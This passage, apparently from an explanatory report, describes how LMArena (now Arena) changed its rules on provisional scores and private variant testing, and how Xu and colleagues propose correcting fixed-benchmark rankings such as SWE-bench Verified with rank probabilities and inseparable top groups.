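LMArena has since changed its rules. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) made a score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), issued under the platform's new name, makes scores provisional for every model first tested anonymously, but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough. Companies can still test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues asked for a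 ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. The 2026 rules include neither and don't require companies to publish how many variants they tried.

Benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks get no new votes, so their operators have to correct the scores from stored results. Xu and colleagues propose publishing each ranking with a corrected score, the probability that each model holds each rank, and groups of models that the data can't separate. When they resampled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders had only a 30.5% and a 29.0% probability of coming first, and 13 of the 173 models belonged to the top group. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, but seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated inflation of the leaders' score.
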